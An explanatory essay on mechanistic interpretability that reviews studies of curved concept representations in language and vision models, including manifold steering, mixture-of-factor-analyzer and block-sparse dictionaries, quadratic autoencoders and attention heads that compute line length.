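Turning one latent up or down moves an activation in a straight line. If a concept lies on a curve, a researcher can instead move the activation along the curve and check whether the intermediate outputs differ. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares the two routes, mostly in Llama 3.1 8B.

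### One curve for activations and one for outputs

Their weekday task consists of 49 questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each question in layer 28, about three layers before the output. They reduced the activations to 64 dimensions with PCA and averaged them across questions with the same correct answer, which gave one point for each day. Then they fitted a spline, a smooth curve that passes exactly through all seven points.

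They built a second curve from the model's outputs. For each question, they recorded the probability of each weekday and put all other tokens into one "other" category. They averaged these distributions by answer and measured how far apart two distributions $p$ and $q$ are with the Hellinger distance:

$$d_H(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,\big\|\sqrt{p} - \sqrt{q}\big\|$$

This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. It is an ordinary distance between lists of the square roots of the probabilities, so the researchers could fit a spline to the outputs too. They call the two curves the activation manifold and the behaviour manifold. The outputs also form a loop in calendar order, because the model gives most of the leftover probability to the days next to its answer.

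Wurgaft and colleagues repeated this for letters of the alphabet, months and people's ages. In each task, they checked whether distances along the activation curve matched distances along the behaviour curve. In the age task, the correlation was 0.999. When they used straight-line distances between activations instead, it fell to 0.36.

### Moving from one answer to another

To steer from one day to another, the researchers placed 50 points along a route between the two days' average activations. They replaced the activation in 16 prompts with each point in turn and averaged the outputs. Probability passed from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. In the example in Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, steering along the line also made the model predict tokens that weren't weekdays.

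For each output $p$ along a route, Wurgaft and colleagues found the nearest point $q$ on the behaviour curve and calculated

$$-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\, q_i}$$

The sum inside the logarithm is 1 if the distributions are identical. Adding up the results for all 50 points gives a score for how far the route departs from the model's natural outputs. On average, the straight line's score was 2.8 times the curve's. The weekday scores, 0.34 and 0.93, are both small. If the 0.93 were spread evenly over the 50 points, the overlap at each point would be about 98 percent. For ages, the line's score of 13.49 would mean an overlap of only 76 percent.

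The researchers also ran the test in reverse. They picked a path along the behaviour curve and searched for activations that produced those outputs. The search started from a straight line and didn't use the activation curve, but the path it found bent towards that curve. The last two columns of the table show how closely each path followed the activation curve, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | Distance correlation, curve | Distance correlation, line | Departure, curve | Departure, line | $R^2$, path found from outputs | $R^2$, line |
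|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

For months, letters and ages, the search included a small penalty that kept the activation's length close to its lengths at the two ends of the path. On a circle around the origin, this penalty alone would push a path off the chord and towards the arc. The weekday search didn't use the penalty, so its result is the cleanest of the four.

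### The chord from Monday to Thursday

The idealised weekday circle could explain the jumps. Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, so the midpoint of the straight line between them is $\cos 77° \approx 0.22$ from the centre. The midpoint is 0.62 from the centre for days two steps apart, and 0.90 for neighbouring days.

Suppose that later layers score each day by taking the dot product of the activation with that day's direction and multiplying it by 10, and that an unrelated word always scores 5. The model outputs whichever answer scores highest.

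| Share of the route | Curve: angle, length | Answer | Line: angle, length | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0°, 1 | Monday | 0°, 1 | Monday |
| 1/4 | 39°, 1 | Tuesday | 12°, 0.54 | Monday |
| 1/2 | 77°, 1 | Tuesday or Wednesday | 77°, 0.22 | Unrelated word |
| 3/4 | 116°, 1 | Wednesday | 143°, 0.54 | Thursday |
| 1 | 154°, 1 | Thursday | 154°, 1 | Thursday |

Steering along the straight line from Monday to Thursday never gives Tuesday or Wednesday as the answer. The activation points closest to Tuesday from 36 to 50 percent of the way and to Wednesday from 50 to 64 percent, but it is so short there that neither day scores above 3.2, and the unrelated word scores highest. A circle and a simple linear readout are enough to produce this result. Later layers don't have to detect the curve or treat points off it differently.

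*PersonaManifold* (2026), which applies curved steering to the personas a language model can adopt, reports that the curved and straight routes nearly coincide where the set of activations is close to flat. It recommends dividing the distance along the curve by the straight-line distance to predict whether following the curve will help. On the weekday circle, this ratio is 1.03 for neighbouring days and 1.38 for days three steps apart, so the choice of route should matter more for days further apart.

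### A grid of words and a car on a hill

The order of weekdays appears throughout a model's training text. To test an order that doesn't, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words, such as "film" and "rain", to the squares of a five-by-five grid. They gave Llama a random walk of 2,048 words, in which each word came from a square next to the previous word's. Earlier work had shown that, with a long enough walk, a model predicts words from neighbouring squares and its activations take on the grid's layout.

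The researchers fitted a curved sheet to the average activations for the 25 squares. Distances along this sheet correlated with distances between outputs at 0.99, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. On a nine-by-nine grid rolled into a cylinder, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.81. Moving along one coordinate of the five-by-five sheet changed the predicted row but barely changed the column, and moving along the other did the reverse. Moving in a straight line again produced jumps. So this kind of arrangement can form from the prompt alone.

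In a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, they found that when the questions added as many as 20 days, the weekday activations formed a series of circles, one for each range of additions, stacked into a rough cylinder. Moving around a circle for larger additions still gave the days in order, but the model was less certain of each one. Position around the cylinder represents the day, and position along its length correlates with the model's uncertainty.

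The researchers also trained a small network on images from Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car builds up momentum to escape from a valley. The network predicts the next frame from the current one and an action. When they moved its activation in a straight line between two positions of the car, the car first appeared blurred or in an ambiguous place, then jumped to the end position. When they moved the activation along the fitted curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill.

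The distance correlations here were 0.99 for the curve and 0.06 for the straight line, but they are much weaker evidence than the frames. The "behaviour" in this test is a distribution over positions that the researchers calculated from the activation's distance to points on the activation curve, so a curve fitted to that distribution will almost inevitably match the activation curve.

### How much depends on the setup

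Even in the language tasks, distance along the curve would correlate highly for points with no meaningful arrangement. Suppose the 91 ages had unrelated directions, all of the same length and nearly at right angles. Every pair would be about the same distance apart, so straight-line distance would not track the difference in age. But the steps along a curve drawn through the points in order of age would be about equal, so distance along it would match the difference in age almost perfectly. We therefore can't tell from the correlations of 0.999 and 0.36 whether the model arranges ages along a curve or represents them as unrelated labels.

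The steering results have a similar weakness. The curve passes through the average activation for every answer between the two ends, so if each average produces its own answer, the model has to give the answers in order. A straight line between two unrelated labels would also miss all the others. Even in the reverse test, the target outputs name each answer in turn, so the resulting path must pass through activations that produce those answers.

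The researchers supplied the order of the letters and ages. They ordered the weekdays and months by each point's angle in the first two principal components, so the calendar order came from the model, although they had chosen the concept and a closed curve beforehand. The weekday and month results are therefore better evidence of a real curve than the letter and age results. Drawing both curves through the ages in a random order would show how much the age result depends on the true order.

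Their measure of naturalness also favours the curve. Suppose the model answers every question confidently, so it never naturally splits its probability evenly between two days. An even split between Monday and Tuesday still scores about 0, because the behaviour curve passes through it on the way from one day to the other. An even split between Monday and Thursday gets a worse score, 0.35, although neither split occurs naturally in this example.

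Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the whole activation when steering along the straight line, but along the curve they replaced only the 64 PCA components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. This shouldn't affect the weekday result, because 49 activations can differ in at most 48 dimensions, so the 64 components contain all the differences. For ages, which had 909 questions, steering along the straight line also erased whatever the prompt had contributed outside those components.

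*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) kept the curve and the line in the same 64 dimensions, and used the instruction-tuned version of the model and 21 phrasings of each weekday question. The curve's advantage largely disappeared. Departure from natural outputs was 0.1011 for the curve and 0.1014 for the line on weekdays, 0.115 and 0.112 on months, 0.023 and 0.026 on letters, and 0.208 and 0.188 on ages.

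The weekday comparison is uninformative because steering mostly failed, with the target day the most likely token at the end of the route for only 29 percent of pairs. For months and ages, the target was always the most likely token at the end, and the straight line did slightly better. The curve still passed through 95 percent of the ages in between, so giving the answers in order doesn't guarantee natural outputs.

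Oozeer and colleagues also object that a spline needs labelled averages and a choice between an open and a closed curve. Their alternative uses differences between outputs to learn which movements in activation space matter, then finds a short route by that measure. It scored 0.0085 on weekdays, about a twelfth of the score for either other route, but 0.53 on ages, far worse than both. It also replaces the whole activation, which may explain the weekday result as much as the shape of the route does. To check this, they suggest running the line and the spline in the full space.

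The straight line in these experiments ends at the average activation for another answer, whereas turning up one SAE latent moves every activation by the same vector, regardless of where it ends up. An SAE user could also follow a curve approximately. With the ring of eight latents from earlier, they would turn one latent down while turning its neighbour up, then repeat this with the next pair. Each step is a chord across 45 degrees, so the activation's distance from the centre never falls below 92 percent of the radius.

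*Single Token Geometry 04*, an essay promoting a rival theory called Deep Manifold, makes two criticisms that don't depend on that theory: Wurgaft and colleagues fitted curves to the traces of a computation without describing what produces them, and they gave no mathematical reason why the activation and behaviour curves should match. The choice of layer may partly explain the match. By layer 28, the model has nearly finished computing its answer, so its activations may resemble its outputs whatever shape the concept had in earlier layers.

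Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. In their language tasks, the concept is also the answer. They haven't tested the method on something like sycophancy, which affects a whole response and has no agreed order of values.

### Steering a model's estimate of an average

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, used a task where the outputs can be judged without a fitted curve. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution, so we can calculate the mean and standard deviation of its output.

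With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a curve. Sarfati and colleagues then steered from a mean of 300 towards 700, both along a straight line and along a spline through the average activations. On the straight line, the standard deviation was far above 100 by the time the mean reached 500, while on the spline it stayed much closer to 100.

This could happen, for example, if a point halfway along the line produces a mixture of the two end distributions. An even mixture has a mean of 500, so someone who checked only the mean would think the steering had worked perfectly, but its standard deviation is $\sqrt{100^2 + 200^2} \approx 224$.

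But the model also produces wide distributions without steering. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the numbers in a list from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's mean adjusted quickly, while its standard deviation rose and took about 300 tokens to settle. Steering along the straight line may therefore put the model in a state that it also enters when the evidence changes. The wider distribution is still a side effect for someone who wanted to change only the mean, but it isn't necessarily unnatural.

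The researchers also trained linear classifiers to recognise nine values of the mean. A classifier trained to distinguish 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs of means further along the curve, so its direction was useful only locally. Steering along the difference between the classifier directions for 300 and 700 also changed the standard deviation. Gradually blending the directions of neighbouring classifiers kept the standard deviation steady, but only for means between 300 and 500.

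An independent reproduction confirmed that the standard deviation rises along the straight line and stays nearly constant along the spline. However, directions interpolated between classifiers matched trained ones less closely than Sarfati and colleagues had reported, even with their own code.

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the mean and the standard deviation contribute separately to the activation. They tried to predict the activation for each combination of the two by adding a contribution from the mean's curve to one from the standard deviation's. This failed, and in the reproduction the errors grew with distance from the point where the curves cross. In the additive mixture of manifolds that Bhalla and colleagues proposed, the mean and the standard deviation would therefore have to count as one feature with a two-dimensional manifold, even though each is a single number.

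## Decompositions whose unit is a region or a subspace

In the steering experiments, researchers chose the concepts in advance. Several groups have tried to find curves and similar structure without choosing concepts first, by building dictionaries whose entries are regions or subspaces instead of single directions.

The idea of using regions as units is older than most work on SAEs. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) used the polytope, a flat-sided region in which a network with ReLU neurons acts as a single linear function. It predicted that a direction with several meanings would overlap with several regions that have one meaning each, and that the borders between polytopes would follow borders in meaning. The network's weights determine these borders, so nobody has to fit them to data. But a border occurs wherever any neuron switches on or off, so there are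 too many polytopes to label individually. The paper compares polytopes to atoms and groups of them to molecules.

### A mixture of local models

Shafran and colleagues fit their regions to data, using a statistical model from the 1990s called a mixture of factor analyzers. It assumes that each activation comes from one of $K$ regions. For region $k$,

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, the columns of $W_k$ are its local directions, $z$ holds one coordinate for each of them, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that is independent in each dimension. The coordinates follow a normal distribution around zero, so a region is a cloud stretched along its local directions. Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the observed activations as probable as possible. Unlike an SAE's loss, it has no term for sparsity.

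To assign an activation, the model compares how well the regions explain it. If $\pi_k$ is the share of activations that come from region $k$, the region's responsibility for $x$ is

$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, p(x \mid k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, p(x \mid j)}$$

These responsibilities sum to 1. For each region, the model also estimates the local coordinates $\hat z_k$ that best explain the offset from the centre. The overall reconstruction is the average of the regions' reconstructions, $\mu_k + W_k \hat z_k$, weighted by responsibility.

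In an example with invented numbers, two equally common regions each have one local direction, and the noise has variance 1 in both dimensions. The activation is (2, 6).

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | (2, 1) | (5, 9) |
| Local direction | (0, 3) | (3, 0) |
| Offset of the activation from the centre | (0, 5) | (−3, −3) |
| Distance from the centre | 5 | 4.24 |
| Squared distance, adjusted for spread | 2.5 | 9.9 |
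| Responsibility | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Local coordinate | 1.5 | −0.9 |
| Region's reconstruction | (2, 5.5) | (2.3, 9) |

The activation is nearer to B's centre but belongs to A, because it lies along the direction in which A's activations vary. A's variance is 10 along that direction and 1 across it, so an offset of 5 along it is not unusual. The weighted reconstruction is about (2.0, 5.6), with a second coordinate below 6 because the model treats part of the offset as noise.

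When a region has several local directions, any rotation of them within the subspace they span describes the same cloud of points equally well. The model therefore determines the subspace but not the individual directions.

### What the regions contain

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 mixtures on two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each mixture had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, and each region had ten local directions. Some regions covered a broad theme, such as film genres, and others covered a single word or pattern. In Gemma, one region covered the word "developing", and its local directions separated developing symptoms, developing countries and drug development.

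Larger mixtures had more narrow regions. Gemma's regions tended to be narrow, while most of Llama's were still broad with 32,000 regions. A mixture can also split a broad concept across several regions, each with its own internal coordinates. A language model judged that 61 percent of 670 regions shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

In the paper's table, the SAEs had a lower reconstruction error than the mixtures in eight of the twelve comparisons, although the text reports that they did in every setting. The mixtures did better at all three sizes in layer 8 of Llama, where their error was about a fifth of the SAEs', and at the largest size in layer 18 of Gemma. That is a good result for a method that describes each activation with one region and ten coordinates, although the largest mixture stores about 350,000 vectors, compared with 65,000 or 131,000 in the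 SAEs.

### How much of an activation can people interpret?

The study measured what share of an activation is interpretable. For each method, the researchers split 50 activations into parts, judged whether each part was interpretable, and divided the total length of the interpretable parts by the total length of all parts. This share averaged 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for the SAEs.

However, the two methods faced different tests. For an SAE latent, a language model judged whether an existing description, written from the texts that activate the latent most, related to the text at hand. Such descriptions often fit weak activations badly, so a low score may reflect the description as much as the latent. For the offset within a region, graduate students judged whether the activation's nearest neighbours in the local coordinates had something in common that the most distant points lacked.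 This test is easier to pass because it doesn't require a description that was written in advance to fit the activation.

The formula also favours methods with few, long parts. A mixture's decomposition has only two parts, the centre and the offset. If the centre has length 8 and the offset length 5, a sensible label for the centre alone gives a score of 0.62. Activations in language models tend to share a large common component, which carries no information about the topic. Centres fitted to raw activations include this component, so it counts as interpretable whenever the centre has a good label. An SAE can put it in the decoder bias, which the score leaves out.

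I think the result shows that people can usually recognise what a region and a position within it have in common. It doesn't show that a mixture explains three times as much of an activation as an SAE does. To show that, the same judges would have to apply the same test to both.

### Position and local variation

Causal localisation is a better test because it depends on what the model does. A researcher looks for the part of an activation that holds some variable, copies it from one prompt's activation into another's, and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. Shafran and colleagues used two tasks from an existing benchmark. In one, the variable is the continent, language or country of an entity such as a city, and in the other it is a pointer to the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

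The table gives accuracy in percent. DBM (desiderata-based masking) uses labelled examples to learn which units to swap, and here it also selects parts of the mixtures. DAS (distributed alignment search) learns new directions for the variable from labelled examples.

| Model | Variable | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
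| Gemma | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

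The mixtures beat the SAEs on every variable. But Shafran and colleagues fitted new mixtures to the benchmark's own training data instead of using the large ones trained on general text. The new mixtures had 25 or 50 regions for the city-type tasks and 100 or 250 for multiple choice. A method fitted to a few kinds of prompt has an obvious advantage over a general-purpose SAE.

They then repeated the test on Gemma using only the centres. Accuracy hardly changed on continent (86 percent), language (64 percent) and country (59 percent), but fell from 80 to 39 percent on multiple choice. They conclude that regional position captures the country-type variables, while the answer pointer depends on variation within a region.

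The second half of this conclusion is sound for mixtures of this size. Multiple-choice prompts that differ only in where the correct answer is may well have similar activations and so fall in the same region, in which case knowing the region would not reveal where the answer is. With many more regions, though, these prompts might fall in different ones. Whether a difference counts as position or local variation therefore depends partly on how finely the mixture divides the space.

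The first half needs more care because of another control in the paper. A single factor analysis, which has one centre and one set of directions for all activations, matched the mixture on the country-type tasks, even though it can't hold any information in the choice of region. So a few global directions were enough for these variables, and so were centres without any local directions. These results are compatible because the difference between two centres is itself a direction. The centres-only result therefore doesn't show that the model stores a country as a location rather than along directions.

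On multiple choice, the single factor analysis reached only about 35 percent in both models. Shafran and colleagues take this as evidence that complex variables need local structure. But PCA also uses one set of global directions, and it scored 77.9 percent on Gemma and 74.3 percent on Llama, beating the mixture on Llama. The single factor analysis may have done poorly because it had too few directions. It had 25 or 50, the same number as one region of the mixture, while a mixture with 100 to 250 regions has thousands in total.

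### Moving towards a centre

In the steering test, the two methods again received different treatment. For SAEs, the researchers added a multiple of the latent's direction to the activation. For the mixtures, they moved the activation part of the way to a centre:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mu_k$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, this operation replaces half of the original activation with half of the centre, whereas adding a direction leaves all of the original activation in place. On the circle from earlier, adding a direction a quarter turn away never quite reached the target, but this operation reaches it exactly at $\alpha = 1$.

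The mixtures' median score was roughly twice that of SAE latents on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except in one of Llama's two layers. The score combined how well the text matched the intended concept with how fluent it was. The gain came from matching the concept better, since fluency was slightly lower. In layer 18 of Gemma, for example, fluency was 0.86 for the largest mixture and 1.00 for the SAE, on a scale from 0 to 2.

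Shafran and colleagues also tried each operation on both methods, using 100 latents and 100 centres from that layer:

| | Adding | Moving towards |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.195 | 0.177 |
| Mixture centres | 0.124 | 0.240 |

Which method works better depends on the operation. The researchers gave each method the operation that suits it, which is fair for finding the best tool but makes the result weaker evidence that regions are the model's own units. The prompt was also just "I think that", so the activation held almost nothing worth keeping. If a user wanted the model to answer a question and also mention the sea, erasing half of the activation would do damage that this test didn't measure.

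### Several concepts in one activation

Erasing the rest of the activation reflects a mixture's assumption that each activation comes from one region. But a sentence can be in French, sarcastic, and about a blue car on a Monday, all at once. A sparse sum adds a vector for each of these properties.

Suppose that a weekday alone puts the activation at (4, 0), a colour alone puts it at (0, 4), and the network adds them when both are present, giving (4, 4). An SAE with one latent for the weekday and one for the colour reconstructs (4, 4) exactly. A mixture with one region at each of the first two points and no useful local directions gives each region a responsibility of 0.5 and reconstructs (2, 2), which has the right direction but half the length. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) explains that responsibilities express uncertainty about which region produced the activation.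 Equal responsibilities therefore mean that the two regions are equally likely to have produced it, not that both features are present.

They tested this on artificial data built by adding points from several known manifolds. They matched each manifold to the unit that best predicted its presence, then measured how much of the manifold's contribution that unit reconstructed. The average $R^2$ was 0.38 for the mixture and 0.53 for a TopK SAE. When they kept the mixture's learned subspaces but added up their contributions instead of averaging them, its score rose to 0.88. So the mixture had mostly found the right subspaces but combined them wrongly. Because the data were sums by construction, the test shows how a mixture performs if activations are sums of manifolds, but it doesn't show whether real activations have that structure.

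One way for a mixture to represent combinations is to give each its own region, but the number of regions then multiplies. For the seven weekdays and ten colours from earlier, a mixture needs 70 regions and an additive dictionary needs 17 directions. Adding five languages raises these numbers to 350 and 22.

The other way is to let one concept choose the region and represent the rest with local directions. For instance, each weekday's region could have its own directions for colour. This needs only seven regions, but it stores the colour directions seven times, and the method doesn't link "blue" on Monday with "blue" on Tuesday. A global dictionary would learn "blue" once. The repetition is worthwhile only if the directions differ between regions, as the direction for lightness might between navy and lemon yellow.

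Local units can therefore follow directions that change from place to place, but they lose the efficiency of describing a new combination of concepts with existing parts. Mixtures may do well on real activations because one concept, such as the current word or topic, often accounts for most of what distinguishes an activation, and ten local directions can then cover much of the rest.

### Exemplar partitioning

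Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, takes locality further and does not decompose activations at all. The unit is a cell around an exemplar, which is a single observed activation. The method subtracts a common centre from each activation and scales the result to length 1. If the activation is close enough to an existing exemplar, it joins the nearest exemplar's cell. Otherwise, it becomes a new exemplar. Construction stops when a whole batch of activations produces no new cells.

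Building one dictionary with this method took 3.6 million tokens, compared with 4 billion for a similar SAE. The cells also keep much of the information in the activations. With 203 cells, classifiers that saw only how often a text's tokens fell into each cell were 82 percent as accurate as classifiers that saw the full activations, and with about 20,000 cells they were 90.5 percent as accurate.

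Rumbelow acknowledges that this decomposition does not give weaker features their own cells. Two activations are close if they share the features with the most weight, so coarse cells group activations by their strongest feature, and finer cells split those groups by progressively weaker features. Colour words might first form one cell per colour, then one per colour and language, then one per colour, language and grammatical role, so there is no cell for French alone at any resolution.

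A small experiment on Gemma-2-2B shows this happening. The prompts were a number and two colours, the first colour in brackets, as in "40 (blue) red". With a coarse threshold, the method made three cells, one for each final colour. With a finer threshold, it made a cell for each ordered pair, but never one for the bracketed colour by itself. The distances still held some of the lost information, since with three cells the second-nearest exemplar always matched the bracketed colour. But Rumbelow notes that being near both A and B isn't the same as being their sum.

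On the concept-detection part of AxBench, the cells did better than SAE latents chosen by the same rule. The best exemplar dictionary had an AUROC (the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it) of 0.937, compared with 0.911 for the SAE. The difference of averages from the steering comparison, which needs labelled texts, scored 0.946.

Rumbelow scored each text by the highest cosine similarity between one of its tokens and the mean of the chosen cell. Detection therefore used the mean as a direction and ignored the cell's borders. The result is good evidence that clustering finds useful directions with little compute, but we can infer little from it about whether the concept occupies a bounded region.

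Cells did poorly when the task was to change one attribute of an activation and leave the others alone. A 203-cell dictionary scored about 0.05 for changing the intended attribute, on a version of the city-type tasks where mixture centres did well. The scoring differed, so the numbers aren't comparable, but fitting the regions to the task probably mattered, because a dictionary that covers all kinds of text with 203 cells is likely to put many cities in the same cell.

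### Blocks of directions

A block-sparse featurizer keeps the sum and changes what it adds. Its unit is a block, a small group of directions that spans a subspace. Fel and colleagues write the reconstruction as

$$\hat x = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

where $D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$, $z_g$ is a short list of coordinates, and $S$ is the set of active blocks. In two of their three versions, the encoder keeps the $k$ blocks whose coordinate lists are longest as vectors and sets the rest to zero. Sparsity applies to whole blocks, so all the coordinates of an active block can vary freely. They can also be negative, which means that two directions are enough for the weekday circle that took an SAE four axis latents.

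The length of $z_g$ is meant to measure how strongly the concept is present, and its direction gives the position within the concept. A single latent's value doesn't separate the two. In the ring of eight, one latent had the same value for a concept at full strength, 22.5 degrees from the latent's direction, as for a concept at 92 percent strength exactly in that direction. A block would give these two activations the coordinates (0.92, 0.38) and (0.92, 0).

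The separation isn't perfect. If a block represents temperature along a line through the origin, with cold on one side and heat on the other, then the vector for mild weather has a length near zero and looks the same as the vector for no mention of the weather.

On the artificial sums of manifolds, the three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 achievable with full knowledge of the manifolds. The data matched their assumptions, so this mainly shows that training works. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun also report that the SAE did worse, even when they chose its best group of directions to compare with a single block.

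Most of the evidence from real networks concerns vision. In the image classifier InceptionV1, different neurons and SAE latents respond to curves at different angles, but a single block covered all the angles. Three wave patterns, repeating one, two and three times per full turn, made up 89 percent of that block's variance. In the image model DINOv3, blocks of two to four directions described the activations in the fewest bits. Blocks that could use up to 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

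Fel and colleagues conclude that concepts in DINOv3 typically have two to four dimensions. But part of the saving in bits comes from having fewer active units to identify. Identifying 8 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 89 bits, compared with about 362 for 32 active latents out of 32,768. Grouping directions into a block gives this saving whenever they tend to be active together, whether they form one concept or four that often occur together. In an image generator, one block for coffee controlled the milk pattern, the position of the spoon and the design of the cup. Under Engels and colleagues' definition, these would be separate features if they varied independently.

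Fel and colleagues also suspect that blocks suit language poorly. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried a similar design on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. In Mistral, one group contained the full ring of months in calendar order. The groups also showed less absorption, where one latent captures part of another's concept, but they reconstructed activations less accurately.

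Their mathematical argument shows why single directions struggle. Suppose a feature fills part of a $d$-dimensional subspace and an SAE may use at most $k$ directions for it at a time, with $k$ smaller than $d$. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$, the number of directions in the dictionary must grow at least in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

With one active direction, halving the error takes twice as many directions in two dimensions and eight times as many in four. Once the number of active directions $k$ reaches the dimension $d$, $d$ directions are enough. Even then, extra directions provably lower the usual sparsity penalty, which agrees with the ring of latents whose penalty kept falling as the ring grew.

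### Quadratic latents

*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) proposed a unit that detects curved regions directly, and *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) developed it further. Each latent computes a quadratic function of the activation, $z_i = x^\top W_i x$, where $W_i$ is a matrix built from a few directions. In the simplest case, the latent is the squared dot product of the activation with one direction. Adding and subtracting such squares gives latents whose boundaries are ellipsoids or hyperboloids instead of flat surfaces.

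For the weekday circle, one latent can compute the sum of the squares of the two coordinates. At strength $r$ and angle $\theta$, its value is

$$r^2\cos^2\theta + r^2\sin^2\theta = r^2$$

so it responds equally to every day. The value gives the strength, and the activation's position in the latent's own plane gives the day. Researchers can work out that plane from the weights alone, without running any text through the model. Dooms and Gauderis found an off-centre circle for the first digits of years this way. In language models, Dooms and colleagues found that latents combining several squares reconstructed their target better than single squares did.

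That target is not the activation but $xx^\top$, the table of products of every pair of its coordinates. Since $x$ and $-x$ have the same table, the method can't distinguish an activation from its opposite. It also complicates addition. If an activation is the sum of two features $a$ and $b$, its table is

$$(a+b)(a+b)^\top = aa^\top + bb^\top + ab^\top + ba^\top$$

The last two terms depend on both features. When $a$ and $b$ have equal length and are at right angles, these terms make up half of the table's squared size, and latents for $a$ and $b$ alone can't reproduce them. A quadratic latent can represent a circle as one unit, but two features that add in activation space don't simply add in the space the autoencoder reconstructs.

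## Which parts of the geometry later layers use

Later layers may not use a curve that researchers find in a model's activations. Word statistics alone can arrange the months in a circle, and GPT-2 has a circle of weekdays but can't count forward through the days. Steering gives better evidence that later layers use the curve, but it can succeed even if they treat positions on the curve as unrelated labels.

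Researchers can show that a model uses the shape itself only by finding weights whose operation depends on position along it. For example, a matrix that uses the same rotation to move from each day of the week to the next uses the order of the days, while a lookup table with a separate entry for each day does not. Researchers have traced two mechanisms in this much detail. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, attention heads shift a curve that represents the length of a line of text. Llama 3.1 8B represents the months on a circle, but it does calendar arithmetic on other circles.

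### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. In one prompt, lines can have up to 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word doesn't fit, so the model should predict a newline. Its input is a list of tokens without their lengths, so it has to work out the character counts itself.

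The researchers averaged the activations in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions contained 95 percent of their variance. A linear readout still predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a good linear prediction doesn't show that a model stores a quantity along a single line.

Removing the six-dimensional subspace seriously damaged the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline. Replacing the average for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a newline after "called". Both results could also occur if the 150 counts were unrelated labels, so the evidence that Haiku uses the curve comes from its attention heads.

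An attention head moves information between token positions. It scores the current activation $x$ against an earlier activation $y$,

$$s = (W_Q x)\cdot(W_K y)$$

and copies most from the positions with the highest scores. Here, $x$ contains the current character count $i$, and $y$, at the previous newline, contains the line width $k$. To detect the end of a line, the head needs a high score whenever $i$ is slightly below $k$, whatever the width.

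If both quantities lay along straight lines, the score would be proportional to $i \times k$. A count of 45 would then score 2,250 on a 50-character line and 4,500 on a 100-character line, so the score would be higher on the line with more room left.

A circle makes the comparison possible. Suppose each character takes up 2 degrees, so a count of 45 lies at 90 degrees and a width of 50 at 100 degrees. If $W_Q$ turns the count forward by 10 degrees, the score is

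$$s = \cos\big(2(k-i-5)^\circ\big)$$

which peaks when five characters remain, for every line width.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this, which they call boundary heads. They trained a linear classifier for each count and each width, then compared the classifiers' directions. In the activations, each count's direction was closest to that of the equal width, but the cosine was at most about 0.25. Passing the directions through a boundary head's weights aligned each count with a slightly larger width, with a cosine close to 1. The weights of a random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern. So a boundary head applies roughly the same shift to the whole curve, and such a shift would make no sense if the counts were unrelated labels.

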